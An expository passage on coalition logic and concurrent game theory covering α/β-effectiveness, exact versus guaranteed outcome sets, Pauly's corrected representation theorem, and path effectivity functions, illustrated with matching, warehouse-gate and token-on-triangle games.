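Player 2 can force any set of two results by choosing the right column. For any set of results, either the set or its complement has at least two members, so player 2 can always force one or the other. But player 1 cannot force {X, Y}, since both rows contain Z, and player 2 cannot force {Z}. So the game is not determined.

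*Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) calls a single-step game rectangular if it meets the block condition, meaning that the profiles for each result form a block, and tight if α- and β-effectiveness coincide for every coalition. Games with both properties are exactly those that arise from a turn-based game, so the rest really involve simultaneous choice. The step from 00 has both properties in the reactive version, where player 1 can move before player 2. In the independent version it is rectangular but not tight, because player 2 cannot force {00, 11} and player 1 cannot force the complementary set {01, 10}.

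### Who chooses first

We can turn a simultaneous-move game into a turn-based one by letting one side choose openly before the other in every round. Alur and colleagues explain the coalition quantifier with such a game. The protagonist chooses actions for the players in the coalition C, and the antagonist sees those actions before replying.

When the protagonist chooses first, it can force exactly the sets for which C is α-effective in the original game. Choosing first is a disadvantage, but α-effectiveness already accounts for it, because a strategy that succeeds against every possible reply also succeeds against replies from an opponent who has seen the action. The protagonist's strategy may also depend on the actions of earlier rounds, whereas C's strategies can depend only on states, but this difference doesn't change which sets can be forced.

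If C can force W when the others choose first in every round, then C is β-effective for W in the original game, because given any joint strategy of the others, C can predict their next actions and answer as if it had seen them. The converse needs an additional assumption, because β-effectiveness lets C know the others' entire plan in advance, not just their current actions. It is enough that this turn-based game is determined for W, as it is for all regular goals. Then, if C could not force W by choosing second, the others could force the complement by choosing first, and C would not be β-effective for W.

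In the matching game, the simplest example, the player who chooses second can always get the result they want, which is matching sides for player 1 and different sides for player 2. When both players choose at the same time, neither has this advantage.

We can also include player 2's reply in the same step as player 1's move, as the reactive switch game does. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) represents a sequential procedure by letting player 2 choose a function from player 1's moves to replies. With two moves and two replies there are 2² = 4 functions, which are the columns "off", "on", "same" and "opposite". With n moves and k possible replies to each, there are kⁿ functions, so the table may become much larger than the turn-based game it replaces.

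### Whether histories should record actions

So far, players have seen only the states. In the matching game, a player who sees m knows that the two choices were equal but can't tell from the state whether both were heads or both were tails. We could let strategies depend on the past action profiles as well.

Both conventions are common. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) calls strategies based on states standard for these games, and *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) specifies that players do not observe past actions. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) lets players observe both states and actions. In *Representing Strategies* (2016), the choice makes no difference because at most one action profile leads from any given state to any other, so the states reveal the actions.

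The choice can affect exact outcome sets. Take the reactive switch game, and suppose that player 1 sees past actions and follows this plan:

- in the first step, leave x off;
- if player 2 chose "same" in that step, turn x on in the next;
- otherwise, leave x off forever.

The history 00 00 can arise in two ways, because player 2 may have chosen "off" or "same". So after this history, the plan allows plays in which x turns on and plays in which it stays off. No strategy based on states alone has this outcome set, because such a strategy would have to prescribe one action for player 1 after 00 00, and that action would fix the next value of x.

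The set of all plays in which x stays off is a smaller outcome set. Player 1 can obtain it without seeing any actions, by behaving as if player 2 had chosen "off". The same method works in general.

If a coalition C can force W with strategies that depend on past states and actions, it can also force W with strategies that depend only on past states.

*Construction.* Let τ_C be a joint strategy that uses actions and forces W from q. At each state, fix an order of the possible action profiles. During the play, each member of C keeps an imagined record of states and actions, which initially contains only q. In every round:

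1. Member i takes the action that τᵢ prescribes for the current record.
2. When the next state t appears, each member finds the first profile in the fixed order that leads to t and in which all the members of C act as τ_C prescribes for the record. It adds this profile and t to the record.

Such a profile always exists, because the profile the players actually used is one. The members see the same states and use the same order, so their records agree. The record depends only on the states, so the procedure defines a joint strategy σ_C that also depends only on the states. After histories that cannot occur under σ_C, the members may take any action.

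*Proof.* Let λ be a play in out(q, σ_C). The records for its successive prefixes extend one another. Together they form an infinite record that passes through the states of λ and in which the members always act as τ_C prescribes. Therefore τ_C allows λ. So out(q, σ_C) is contained in the outcome set of τ_C, and hence in W. ∎

The record may be wrong about the others' actions, but it is always consistent with what everybody saw. The outcome set can shrink because the coalition prepares for only one possible explanation of each history and discards the rest. If τ_C needs only finite memory, so does σ_C, because the members can feed the imagined actions to the same machines.

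The converse is immediate, since a player who sees actions can ignore them. The two conventions therefore give the same α-effectiveness, and also the same β-effectiveness, which depends only on what the others can force. The argument relies on perfect information, because members who saw different things might imagine different records.

It also explains why the translation into a set-based game is safe. The new states store the last action profile, so a strategy that depends only on the new states uses the same information as one that depends on the old states and the actions. If we erase the stored profiles, the coalition can force the same sets of plays as before, although its exact outcome sets may differ.

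### Where the actions do matter

*How to Be Both Rich and Happy* (Bulling and Goranko, 2013) lets strategies depend on past actions because many familiar strategies do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who follows tit-for-tat copies the other player's action from the previous round. The graph of this game may have only one state. A strategy based on states can then depend on the round number but not on what the other player did, so it cannot implement tit-for-tat.

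The construction concerns sets of plays, so this does not contradict it. With one state there is only one play, and every coalition can force it. The payoffs depend on the actions, so a goal about payoffs is not a set of plays in our sense. We can include such a goal by storing the last profile in the state, which makes the two conventions agree again.

Actions may also matter when the states already contain everything the players care about. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose to stay or leave. If both stay, the game ends at a state where they each receive 1. If either leaves, the token goes to t, where player 3 chooses one of them to receive 2 and the other receives 0. Player 3 always receives 0.

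If player 3 sees the actions, it can plan to give 0 to a player who leaves alone. Neither player then gains by leaving, so staying is a Nash equilibrium. But if player 3 sees only the states, the history at t is the same whoever left, so it always favours the same player. That player would rather leave and receive 2, so no Nash equilibrium results in both staying.

Every coalition can force the same sets of plays in both cases. However, an equilibrium may depend on punishing the player who deviated, so the other players need to know who it was.

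## Two robots at a warehouse gate: exact outcomes and guaranteed outcomes

Two games may let every coalition force the same sets of outcomes and still differ in what each choice leaves for the other players to decide. Chen and colleagues show this with two robots, a and b, that send commands to a warehouse gate at the same moment. Robot a has the higher authority and can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to b. Robot b can only command "open" or "close". The next state of the gate is as follows.

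| | b: open | b: close |
|---|---|---|
| a: open | open | open |
| a: close | closed | closed |
| a: delegate | open | closed |

In a second version, delegation is broken and the gate closes whenever robot a delegates, so both entries in the last row are "closed". The gate's next state doesn't depend on its current state, so we only need to look at a single step.

We say a coalition can guarantee a set of states in one step if it can force the next state to be in that set. We call the outcome set of a joint action its exact set.

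| Coalition | Guaranteed sets, both versions | Exact sets, delegation works | Exact sets, delegation broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| a | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |
| b | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| a and b | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed} |

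Both versions have the same guaranteed sets, but robot a's exact sets differ. The command "delegate" leaves both states possible when delegation works, but has the same exact set as "close" when delegation is broken.

### Safe and tight

Chen and colleagues describe the difference with two conditions on a set X and a joint action:

- X is safe if it contains every state that can come next;
- X is tight if it contains only states that can come next.

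A set is guaranteed if it is safe for some joint action, and exact if it is both safe and tight for the same joint action. A set that is safe for one joint action and tight for another need not be exact. For example, if a player's two actions have the exact sets {x} and {x, y, z}, then {x, y} is safe for the first and tight for the second, but not exact.

A safe set remains safe when we add states to it, so every set that contains a guaranteed set is also guaranteed. Adding a state that cannot come next makes a tight set lose its tightness. With broken delegation, {open, closed} is safe for a's command "close" but not tight, because the gate cannot be open after that command. It counts as guaranteed only because it contains {closed}.

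We can compute the guaranteed sets from the exact sets by adding all their supersets, but we cannot recover the exact sets from the guaranteed sets. The smallest guaranteed sets are always exact, since each contains an exact set and must be equal to it. But there may be other exact sets, such as {open, closed} when delegation works.

If we keep only the guaranteed sets, we can no longer tell whether a coalition can leave the others an option. Some logics need this information. In the "socially friendly" coalition logic of Goranko and Enqvist, the formula

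[C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ)

means that C has a joint action that guarantees φ and still allows the other players to bring about each of ψ₁, …, ψₖ. If we take φ to be something always true, ψ₁ to be "open" and ψ₂ to be "closed", the formula for robot a is true when delegation works and false when it is broken. Ordinary coalition formulas have the same truth values in both versions.

### Conditions on guaranteed sets

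An effectivity function E assigns to every coalition C a family E(C) of subsets of a fixed set S of results. Every one-step game has such a function, in which E(C) contains the sets that C can guarantee. For now, each player in a game has at least one action, possibly infinitely many, and every action profile leads to exactly one result.

Pauly called an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, list them together with their intuitive meaning. Each holds in every game, for a simple reason:

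- **Liveness:** the empty set is never in E(C), because every action profile has a result.
- **Safety:** S is always in E(C), because every coalition has a joint action and all results lie in S.
- **Outcome monotonicity:** if X is in E(C), so is every larger subset of S, because the same joint action guarantees it.
- **Superadditivity:** if C and D are disjoint, X is in E(C) and Y is in E(D), then X ∩ Y is in E(C ∪ D), because the two coalitions can combine their joint actions, as in turn-based games.
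- **Maximality for the full coalition:** if the complement of X is not in E(∅), then X is in E(N), because some action profile leads into X and all the players together can choose it.

At the gate, for example, the empty coalition cannot guarantee {closed}, so by maximality the two robots together can guarantee {open}.

### Pauly's theorem and its correction

According to Pauly's representation theorem, an effectivity function comes from a game if and only if it is playable, meaning that it meets these conditions. If the theorem holds, we can reason about coalitions' powers from the conditions alone, without describing any actions.

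To prove sufficiency, Pauly turns a playable function E into a game. An action of player i has three parts:

- a proposal for every coalition C that contains i, which is some set in E(C);
- a number;
- a rule that picks one element from every non-empty subset of S.

The players start as one group. If they have all proposed the same set for that group, it stays together. Otherwise it splits into smaller groups, one for each proposed set. The process then repeats within each group until no group splits. Each final group has agreed on a set that E allows it to guarantee. By superadditivity and liveness, these sets have at least one element in common. The sum of the players' numbers determines which player's rule picks the result from the common elements.

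If a non-empty coalition C wants to guarantee a set X in E(C), its members propose X for every coalition that includes them all. This keeps them in the same group, so the result lies in X. C gains no power beyond what E gives it, because the outsiders can propose all of S, choose their numbers so that one of them picks the result, and select any result that C's proposals leave open.

Goranko and colleagues found that the argument fails for the empty coalition, because it has no members who could propose X. The argument also gives the full coalition too much power, because the players could all propose S and pick a result x even if {x} is not in E(N).

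Their counterexample has one player, a, and the natural numbers as results:

- E({a}) contains all infinite sets of numbers;
- E(∅) contains all sets that leave out only finitely many numbers.

This function is playable. The empty set belongs to neither family, the set of all numbers belongs to both, and any superset of a member is a member. Superadditivity holds because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set, and the intersection of two sets that each leave out finitely many numbers also leaves out only finitely many. Maximality holds because if the complement of X is not in E(∅), then X is infinite and therefore in E({a}).

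But no game has this effectivity function. In a game with one player, each action leads to a single number n, so the player can guarantee {n}, which is not infinite. Goranko and colleagues argue from the empty coalition instead. In any game, the smallest set that the empty coalition can guarantee is the set of all results that can occur. But E(∅) has no smallest set, because removing a number from any set in E(∅) leaves a smaller set that is also in E(∅).

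The missing condition is that E(∅) has a smallest set. A playable function with this property is called truly playable, and Goranko and colleagues prove that the truly playable functions are exactly those that come from games. They also give an equivalent condition, which is that whenever the full coalition N can guarantee X, it can guarantee {x} for some x in X.

*Proof of the equivalence.* Suppose that E(∅) has a smallest set Z, and that N can guarantee X but cannot guarantee {x} for any x in X. By maximality, the empty coalition can guarantee S without x, for every x in X. Z is contained in each of these sets, so Z and X are disjoint. By superadditivity, N can then guarantee the empty set, which contradicts liveness.

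Conversely, suppose the condition on N holds, and let Z be the set of all x for which N can guarantee {x}. Every set in E(∅) contains Z, since otherwise superadditivity would again give the empty set. And Z itself is in E(∅). If it were not, then by maximality N could guarantee the complement of Z, and hence {x} for some x outside Z, which contradicts the definition of Z. ∎

Goranko and colleagues repair Pauly's construction by letting the players' rules pick only outcomes in Z. If S is finite, no repair is necessary, because superadditivity implies that the intersection of all the sets in E(∅) is also in E(∅), so it is the smallest set in E(∅). Pauly's theorem is therefore correct when there are finitely many outcomes.

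Another solution is to add a player who settles whatever the others leave open. In the counterexample, player a could choose an infinite set of numbers and the extra player could choose a number from it, which would give player a exactly the power that E describes. Goranko and colleagues show that one extra player is always enough to give every non-empty coalition of the original players the power that a playable function assigns to it. They also show that formulas of coalition logic cannot distinguish playable from truly playable functions, so the correction does not change which formulas are valid.

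### Three assumptions about games

Li and Ju argue that the usual definition of a game contains three assumptions that do not always hold. In a paper of July 2026 on representation theorems for games whose players may be unable to combine their choices freely, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes illustrate each assumption with an everyday case:

- **Everyone always has a move (seriality).** A game of rock-paper-scissors ends when somebody wins, and the players then have nothing left to do.
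- **Choices combine freely (independence).** Two people are in a room with one chair. Either can sit down, but they cannot both do so at once.
- **The joint action fixes the result (determinism).** If somebody tilts a table with a vase on it, the vase may or may not fall.

To allow for such cases, we assign each action profile a set of possible results, which is empty if the players cannot carry out the profile. The exact set of a coalition's joint action is the union of the result sets of all profiles that include that action. The joint action is available if its exact set is not empty. In the room with one chair, "a sits" and "b sits" are each available because the other player can stand, but no available profile includes both.

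Each assumption can be imposed or not, which gives eight classes of games. The classes overlap because a game can satisfy assumptions that its class does not impose. The class with no assumptions contains all the others.

In every class, the exact sets at a state have four properties:

1. The empty coalition has at most one exact set, because it has only one joint action.
2. No exact set is empty, because an unavailable joint action does not count.
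3. If D contains C, every exact set of D lies inside some exact set of C, because D's joint action includes an action for each member of C.
4. If D contains C, every exact set of C is a union of exact sets of D, one for each way in which the additional members can act.

Each assumption gives the exact sets another property. If everyone always has a move, every coalition has at least one exact set. If choices combine freely and X and Y are exact sets of disjoint coalitions C and D, then some exact set of C ∪ D lies inside X ∩ Y. If the joint action determines the result, every exact set of the full coalition has a single element.

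### Two players

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proved that for two players these properties are sufficient in all eight classes. Any families of sets that have the four properties and the properties for the chosen assumptions are the exact sets of some game in that class.

Their construction gives each player three copies of every action. There is a shorter one with only two copies, which uses the matching game.

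*Construction.* An action of player a consists of an exact set X of a, an exact set Z of the full coalition that lies inside X, and one side of a coin. We can read Z as a wish. Player b chooses an exact set Y of b, a wish inside Y and a side of the coin in the same way. If the coins match, a's wish counts, and otherwise b's does. The possible results are:

- the wish that counts, if it lies inside X ∩ Y;
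- otherwise, some fixed exact set of the full coalition inside X ∩ Y;
- if there is no such set, none, and the players cannot carry out this pair of actions.

*Proof.* Take any action in which player a chooses the exact set X. All its results lie in X. Let Z be any exact set of the full coalition inside X. By property 3, Z also lies inside some exact set Y of b. If b chooses Y, wishes for Z and shows the opposite side of the coin from a, the possible results are exactly Z. By property 4, the union of these sets Z is X, so the action's exact set is X. The argument for player b is the same, except that a shows the same side of the coin as b.

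Every exact set of the full coalition occurs, because both players can wish for it, and no other set occurs. If the empty coalition has an exact set, then by properties 3 and 4 it has only one, which is the union of the sets that occur. If it has none, then by property 3 no coalition has an exact set, and the game has no available actions.

The extra properties carry over too. If every coalition has an exact set, both players have actions. If every X ∩ Y contains an exact set of the full coalition, every pair of actions is available. If the exact sets of the full coalition are single elements, every available pair has one result. ∎

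Having a common element in X and Y every time is not enough for free combination. The full version of the paper, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026), gives a counterexample. Suppose that a, b and the full coalition all have the same two exact sets, {t₁, t₂} and {t₂, t₃}. If a chooses the first and b the second, only t₂ can follow, but {t₂} is not an exact set of the full coalition.

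If all three assumptions hold, the conditions are much simpler. Each player must have at least one exact set, every exact set of a must share an element with every exact set of b, and the two families must have the same union. The exact sets of the empty and full coalitions follow from these. Chen and colleagues explain that the simpler conditions follow from an earlier result by van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist.

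The full version also characterises the guaranteed sets of two players in all eight classes.

### Three or more players

With three players, the four properties are no longer sufficient. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with players a, b and c and results t₁, t₂, u and v.

| Coalition | Exact sets |
|---|---|
| a | {t₁, t₂, u}, {t₁, t₂, v} |
| a and b | {t₁, t₂, u}, {t₁}, {t₂}, {v} |
| a and c | {t₁, t₂, v}, {t₁}, {t₂}, {u} |
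| a, b and c | {t₁, t₂}, {t₁}, {t₂}, {u}, {v} |
| all others | {t₁, t₂, u, v} |

Suppose a game had these exact sets, and take an action profile with the exact set {t₁, t₂}. The part chosen by a and b must have an exact set that contains both t₁ and t₂, and the only one is {t₁, t₂, u}. For the same reason, the part chosen by a and c has the exact set {t₁, t₂, v}. Both parts include the same action of a, so the exact set of that action must contain all four results, but a has no such exact set.

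The four properties compare a coalition only with coalitions that contain it. They do not require two overlapping coalitions, such as {a, b} and {a, c}, to agree on the action of their common member. This omission cannot cause a problem with two players, because different coalitions then overlap only if one contains the other.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues found a condition that works for any finite number of players, as long as we do not assume free combination. The condition uses power profiles. A power profile assigns one exact set to each coalition, such that adding players to a coalition never adds elements to its set. Each set represents what an action profile would leave open if we knew only that coalition's actions.

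The condition replaces properties 3 and 4. There must be a collection of power profiles in which every exact set of every coalition appears. For any profile P in the collection and any coalition C, the set that P assigns to C must also be the union of the sets that the full coalition receives in all profiles of the collection that agree with P on C and on every smaller coalition within C.

We can test this without searching through all collections. If any collection is suitable, the largest one that meets the union requirement is too. When there are finitely many states, we can find this largest collection by starting with all power profiles and repeatedly removing those that violate the requirement, much as the shrinking procedure removed states at the railroad crossing. In the counterexample, no power profile assigns {t₁, t₂} to the full coalition, so the test fails.

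For guaranteed sets without free combination, the conditions are simpler and again work for any finite number of players:

- if the empty coalition can guarantee anything, it has a smallest guaranteed set T;
- no coalition can guarantee the empty set;
- a guaranteed set remains guaranteed if we remove all elements outside T;
- a larger coalition can guarantee everything that a smaller one within it can.

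If everyone always has a move, every coalition must also be able to guarantee some set. If the joint action fixes the result, the full coalition must be able to guarantee {x} for every x in T. Guaranteed sets are easier to characterise because different families of exact sets can produce the same guaranteed sets, so the proof can use any convenient family that produces them.

### What free combination leaves open

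When three or more players can combine their choices freely, nobody has yet characterised the exact sets in terms of the sets alone. Chen and colleagues characterise them using an abstract set of action profiles, specifying for each player which profiles have the same action for that player. This covers all eight classes, but it comes close to describing the game itself.

An obvious attempt is to require that power profiles combine freely. For any two profiles in the collection and any two disjoint coalitions, some profile in the collection would have to agree with the first on one coalition and with the second on the other. Every game with free combination meets this requirement, but a further example shows that it is not sufficient. There are three players and two results, u₀ and u₁:

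- the empty coalition and each single player have only the exact set {u₀, u₁};
- each pair and the full coalition have exactly the sets {u₀} and {u₁}.

Two power profiles, one for each result, meet the requirement, but no game with free combination has these exact sets. Suppose one did. Then any two players' actions would settle the result. Let α₀ and β₀ be actions of a and b that lead to u₀, let α₁ and β₁ be actions of a and b that lead to u₁, and let γ be any action of c. Since (α₀, β₀, γ) leads to u₀, β₀ and γ guarantee u₀ whatever a does. Since (α₁, β₁, γ) leads to u₁, α₁ and γ guarantee u₁ whatever b does. The profile (α₁, β₀, γ) would therefore lead to both u₀ and u₁, which is impossible.

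A simple game without free combination has these exact sets. Each player picks one of three colours, and the only possible profiles have colours that are all the same, which lead to u₀, or all different, which lead to u₁. Any two players' colours determine the result, but one player's colour does not.

The example causes no difficulty for guaranteed sets. In a majority vote between u₀ and u₁, any two players can guarantee whichever result they choose, but a player alone can't guarantee either one. If the two vote differently, the third player decides, so {u₀, u₁} is also an exact set of each pair.

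The table shows which theorems characterise the two kinds of sets for three or more players. "Open" in the column for exact sets means that only the characterisation with abstract action profiles is available.

| Assumptions imposed | Exact sets | Guaranteed sets |
|---|---|---|
| none | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| always a move | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| fixed result | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| always a move, fixed result | July 2026 | July 2026 |
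| free combination | open | open |
| always a move, free combination | open | open |
| free combination, fixed result | open | open |
| all three | open | Pauly's theorem, as corrected |

The last row covers ordinary simultaneous-move games. For these games with three or more players, we therefore know exactly which families of guaranteed sets are possible, but we have no comparable description of the exact sets. Chen and colleagues also leave open which families can arise when there are finitely many states and actions, because their construction may need infinitely many actions even for finitely many states.

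## A token on three squares: describing a coalition's power by sets of infinite plays

The robots at the warehouse gate acted only once. If players repeat such a step forever, every joint strategy has an exact set of infinite plays, and we can again ask which families of sets are possible. Goranko and Jamroga study this question with a repeated matching game on a triangular board. Its squares are x, y and z in clockwise order, and a token starts on one of them. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to push or wait. Player 1 can push the token only clockwise and player 2 only anticlockwise, so two pushes cancel out.

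| | player 2: push | player 2: wait |
|---|---|---|
| player 1: push | token stays | one square clockwise |
| player 1: wait | one square anticlockwise | token stays |

From x, the coalitions have the following exact sets for a single step.

| Coalition | Exact sets from x |
|---|---|
| nobody | {x, y, z} |
| player 1 | {x, y} by pushing, {x, z} by waiting |
| player 2 | {x, z} by pushing, {x, y} by waiting |
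| both | {x}, {y}, {z} |

The same is true of the other two squares. A single player chooses which of the two neighbouring squares to rule out, and the token can then either stay or move to the other neighbour. Together, the players can send the token to any square.

### What one player can force

Suppose that the token is on x and player 1 wants to keep it off z. Player 1 can push whenever the token is on x and wait whenever it is on y. From x the token then stays or moves to y, and from y it stays or moves back to x. The strategy needs a value for z too, but the token never gets there. The outcome set from x is

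W = the set of all infinite sequences of x and y that begin with x.

Player 2 decides in every round whether the token stays or moves, so W contains as many plays as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. By symmetry, player 1 can keep the token off any one square other than the token's starting square.

But player 1 cannot bring the token to a square of its choice. Player 2 may match player 1's action in every round, so the play x^ω, in which the token stays on x forever, belongs to every outcome set of player 1 from x. At x, the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬z is therefore true and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F z is false. Player 1 cannot hold the token on x either, since each action allows the token to move to one of the neighbours.

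Player 1 has 2³ = 8 memoryless strategies, one for each way of assigning "push" or "wait" to the three squares. From x they have only six outcome sets:

- Two outcome sets keep the token on x and one neighbour. Each belongs to two strategies, because the action on the third square has no effect.
- Two allow the token to circle the board in one direction.
- Two allow the token to leave x but never to return, although it can keep moving between y and z.

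Player 2 can also rule out either neighbour at every step, so the two players have the same outcome sets. To keep the token off z, player 2 waits on x and pushes on y. If both players follow their strategies for this goal, their actions never match, and the token alternates between x and y. Each player's outcome set is W, so their intersection is also W, but the joint outcome set contains only the play (xy)^ω. The joint outcome set is thus smaller than the intersection by uncountably many plays, compared with one play in the one-step matching game.

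### What both players can force

On every square, the two players have a joint action for each possible next square. With perfect recall, they can therefore agree on any infinite sequence of squares that begins with x and follow it.

If the players use memoryless strategies, the token moves to the same next square every time it is on x, and likewise for y and z. So it eventually returns to a square it has already visited and repeats that cycle forever. We can count the plays from x by the number of different squares they visit. In the table, ω applies only to the letter or bracket directly before it, so xy^ω is the play x y y y ….

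| Squares visited | Possible orders | Squares to return to | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x^ω |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | (xy)^ω, xy^ω, (xz)^ω, xz^ω |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | (xyz)^ω, x(yz)^ω, xyz^ω, (xzy)^ω, x(zy)^ω, xzy^ω |

This makes 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 plays. The players have many more joint strategies. Each square allows four joint actions, so there are 4³ = 64 memoryless joint strategies. Two of the four joint actions leave the token where it is, so these strategies give only 3³ = 27 ways of assigning a next square to each square. Many of the 27 differ only on squares that the token never reaches from x.

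If the players could send the token anywhere on a board with n squares, the same count would give

1·1 + 2·(n − 1) + 3·(n − 1)(n − 2) + … + n·(n − 1)!

plays from a given square, which is 49 for n = 4. The number is finite for every finite board. With finite memory, the players can already force infinitely many plays, such as xxy^ω, in which the token stays on x for one round and then moves to y for good.

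### Path effectivity functions

A path effectivity function E assigns to every coalition C a non-empty family E(C) of sets of plays. Goranko and Jamroga obtain such a function from a game by choosing a class Σ of strategies, such as all memoryless ones or all those with perfect recall, and collecting the exact outcome sets:

E(C) = { ⋃ out(q, σ_C) over all states q : σ_C is a joint strategy for C from Σ }.

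Each set in E(C) combines the outcomes of one joint strategy from every starting state. For a set V of plays, let V(q) be the set of plays in V that start at q. If V comes from the joint strategy σ_C, then V(q) is out(q, σ_C).

The 2012 paper also says that the full coalition's family consists of sets with a single play. This is true only for a fixed starting state. Under the definition above, each set contains one play from each state. In the token game, the two players' joint memoryless family consists of 27 sets of three plays each. For example, the strategy that always sends the token to y gives the set {xy^ω, y^ω, zy^ω}.

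The families contain exact sets and not all their supersets, because exact sets can also show what a coalition settles by its choice. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli 2026) gives the example of two children who make a clay animal. Alice moulds it while Bob picks a colour without looking, so Alice determines its shape and Bob its colour. An agent determines the answer to a question if the answer is open beforehand but each of the agent's actions settles it. If delegation is broken, robot a at the warehouse gate determines in this sense whether the gate will be open, but if delegation works it does not, because a can delegate and leave the question to robot b. The guaranteed sets do not capture this difference.

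This idea extends from actions to strategies. In the token game, neither player alone determines anything about the play from x. Suppose that each of player 1's strategies settled some question about the play. Their outcome sets all contain x^ω, so the answer would be the same for all of them. Since every play from x belongs to one of these sets, the answer would already be fixed before player 1 chose a strategy. With perfect recall, the two players together determine the answer to every question about the play.

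### One function for every goal

In one-step games, an effectivity function lists the sets of states that a coalition can guarantee. For longer games, a similar list of the sets S of squares for which a coalition can achieve some goal depends on the type of goal, as the following table shows for a token that starts on x.

| Goal | Sets S for player 1 | Sets S for both players |
|---|---|---|
| next square in S | {x, y}, {x, z}, {x, y, z} | every non-empty set |
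| always in S | {x, y}, {x, z}, {x, y, z} | every set that contains x |
| eventually in S | every set that contains x | every non-empty set |

For formulas in which one temporal operator follows each coalition quantifier, Goranko and Jamroga use three functions, for "next", "always" and "until". The "until" function lists pairs of sets, and the function for "eventually" can be derived from it. One can compute the "always" and "until" functions from the "next" function, using growing and shrinking procedures like those for the railroad crossing.

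Each further type of goal, such as "infinitely often in S" or "in S at two successive positions", needs another function and another calculation, and there are infinitely many types.

A path effectivity function covers them all with a single rule. If φ is any condition on plays, then

⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at q if and only if E(C) contains a set V such that every play in V(q) satisfies φ.

The rule works because the sets in E(C) contain entire plays. To test a new type of goal, we only need to know which plays satisfy it, so the condition φ need not be expressible in temporal logic.

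The function still depends on the class of strategies, which can matter when more than one operator follows a quantifier. Starting from x, both players together need memory to ensure X x ∧ X X y, which means that the token stays on x for one round and then moves to y. None of the 11 plays they can produce without memory begins with x x y.

### Conditions for memoryless strategies

We can now ask which path effectivity functions come from games, beginning with memoryless strategies. Goranko and Jamroga first list some general conditions, most of which resemble those for one-step games:

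- every set in every family contains a play from each state;
- if C is part of D, every set in E(D) lies inside some set in E(C);
- if C and D are disjoint, V is in E(C) and W is in E(D), then some set in E(C ∪ D) lies inside V ∩ W;
- the empty coalition has exactly one set, which contains every play that occurs in any of the families;
- from a fixed starting state, each set of the full coalition contains exactly one play.

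Three more conditions concern the strategies themselves.

V is **regular** if, whenever a history begins some play in V and ends at q, its possible continuations in V are exactly the plays in V(q), regardless of how the token got to q. The set {xy^ω, (yz)^ω, z^ω} is not regular, because the token stays on y if it comes from x but moves to z if it starts on y. Of the 11³ = 1331 sets formed by choosing one of the 11 possible plays from each of the three squares, only the 27 that come from a single memoryless strategy are regular.

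**Limit closure.** Every set in the family is closed, as all outcome sets are.

**Convexity** means that a coalition can freely combine its choices at different states. Suppose we pick a set V_q in E(C) for each state q and look only at the first steps of the plays in V_q(q). Then the set of all plays whose every step is one of these must also be in E(C). In the token game, for example, player 1 has one set for always pushing and another for always waiting. If we take the first set's steps at x and the second set's steps at y and z, the plays made up of these steps form the set for pushing on x and waiting elsewhere.

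Regularity and limit closure together mean that V consists of all the plays that we can build from its steps.

*Proof.* Let λ be a play in which every step also occurs somewhere in V. By regularity, each of these steps also begins some play in V. So λ[0, 1] begins a play in V. If λ[0, k] begins a play in V, then by regularity we can continue it like any play in V that starts at λ[k]. One of those plays goes to λ[k+1] first, so λ[0, k+1] begins a play in V as well. By induction every prefix of λ does, and since V is closed, it contains λ. ∎

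This reduces the question about infinite plays to a question about single steps. For a state q, let Step(q, C) be the family that contains, for each V in E(C), the set of possible next states we get from V(q).

**Representation theorem for memoryless strategies.** Suppose that every set in every family contains a play from each state. Then E is the path effectivity function of some simultaneous-move game with memoryless strategies if and only if

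- each family E(C) is regular, limit-closed and convex;
- for each state q, the families Step(q, C) are the exact sets of the coalitions in some one-step game.

*Proof.* A memoryless joint strategy fixes one joint action at each state. Its outcomes are all the plays whose steps these actions allow, so the set of outcomes is regular and closed. The family is convex because the coalition can choose its joint action at each state separately. The second condition holds because the one-step game at q has exactly these sets.

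Conversely, suppose that both conditions hold. At each state q, we play the one-step game given by the second condition, which yields a game with the original states. A memoryless joint strategy for C picks a set from Step(q, C) at each q, and its outcomes are all the plays with these steps. By convexity, they form a set in E(C). Now take any V in E(C). For each q, the set of first steps in V(q) is an exact set of C, so C has a joint action for it. These joint actions make up a memoryless strategy. By regularity and limit closure, its outcomes are exactly the plays in V. ∎

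### Where the 2012 conditions fall short

Goranko and Jamroga state a theorem without the second condition. Their proof sketch also begins with the possible first steps, but then adds all supersets and uses the corrected version of Pauly's theorem to build a one-step game at each state. The resulting game has the right guaranteed sets, but its exact sets may be wrong, as in the warehouse gate example.

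An example with one player and two squares, x and y, shows that the theorem itself needs another condition. Suppose that the empty coalition's only set contains all infinite sequences of x and y, and that the player's only set is {x^ω, y^ω}. All the conditions in the 2012 paper hold. But the token can move from x to y, so the player must have an action that moves it there. The player's set contains no play with that move, so no game has these families.

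The 2012 list lacks a condition that Chen and colleagues call decomposition, which requires every exact set of a coalition to be a union of exact sets of any larger coalition. In the example, when the coalition is empty, the token can end up on x or y after one step from x, so the player must have exact sets that together contain both squares. The list includes only the opposite requirement, that each set of the larger coalition lie inside a set of the smaller one.

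The original convexity condition is also too weak. It applies only if the sets V_q(q) already fit together, in the sense that a play that leads from one state to another continues there as the set for the second state prescribes. Suppose the player has three sets:

- {x^ω, y^ω};
- {x^ω, yx^ω};
- {xy^ω, y^ω}.

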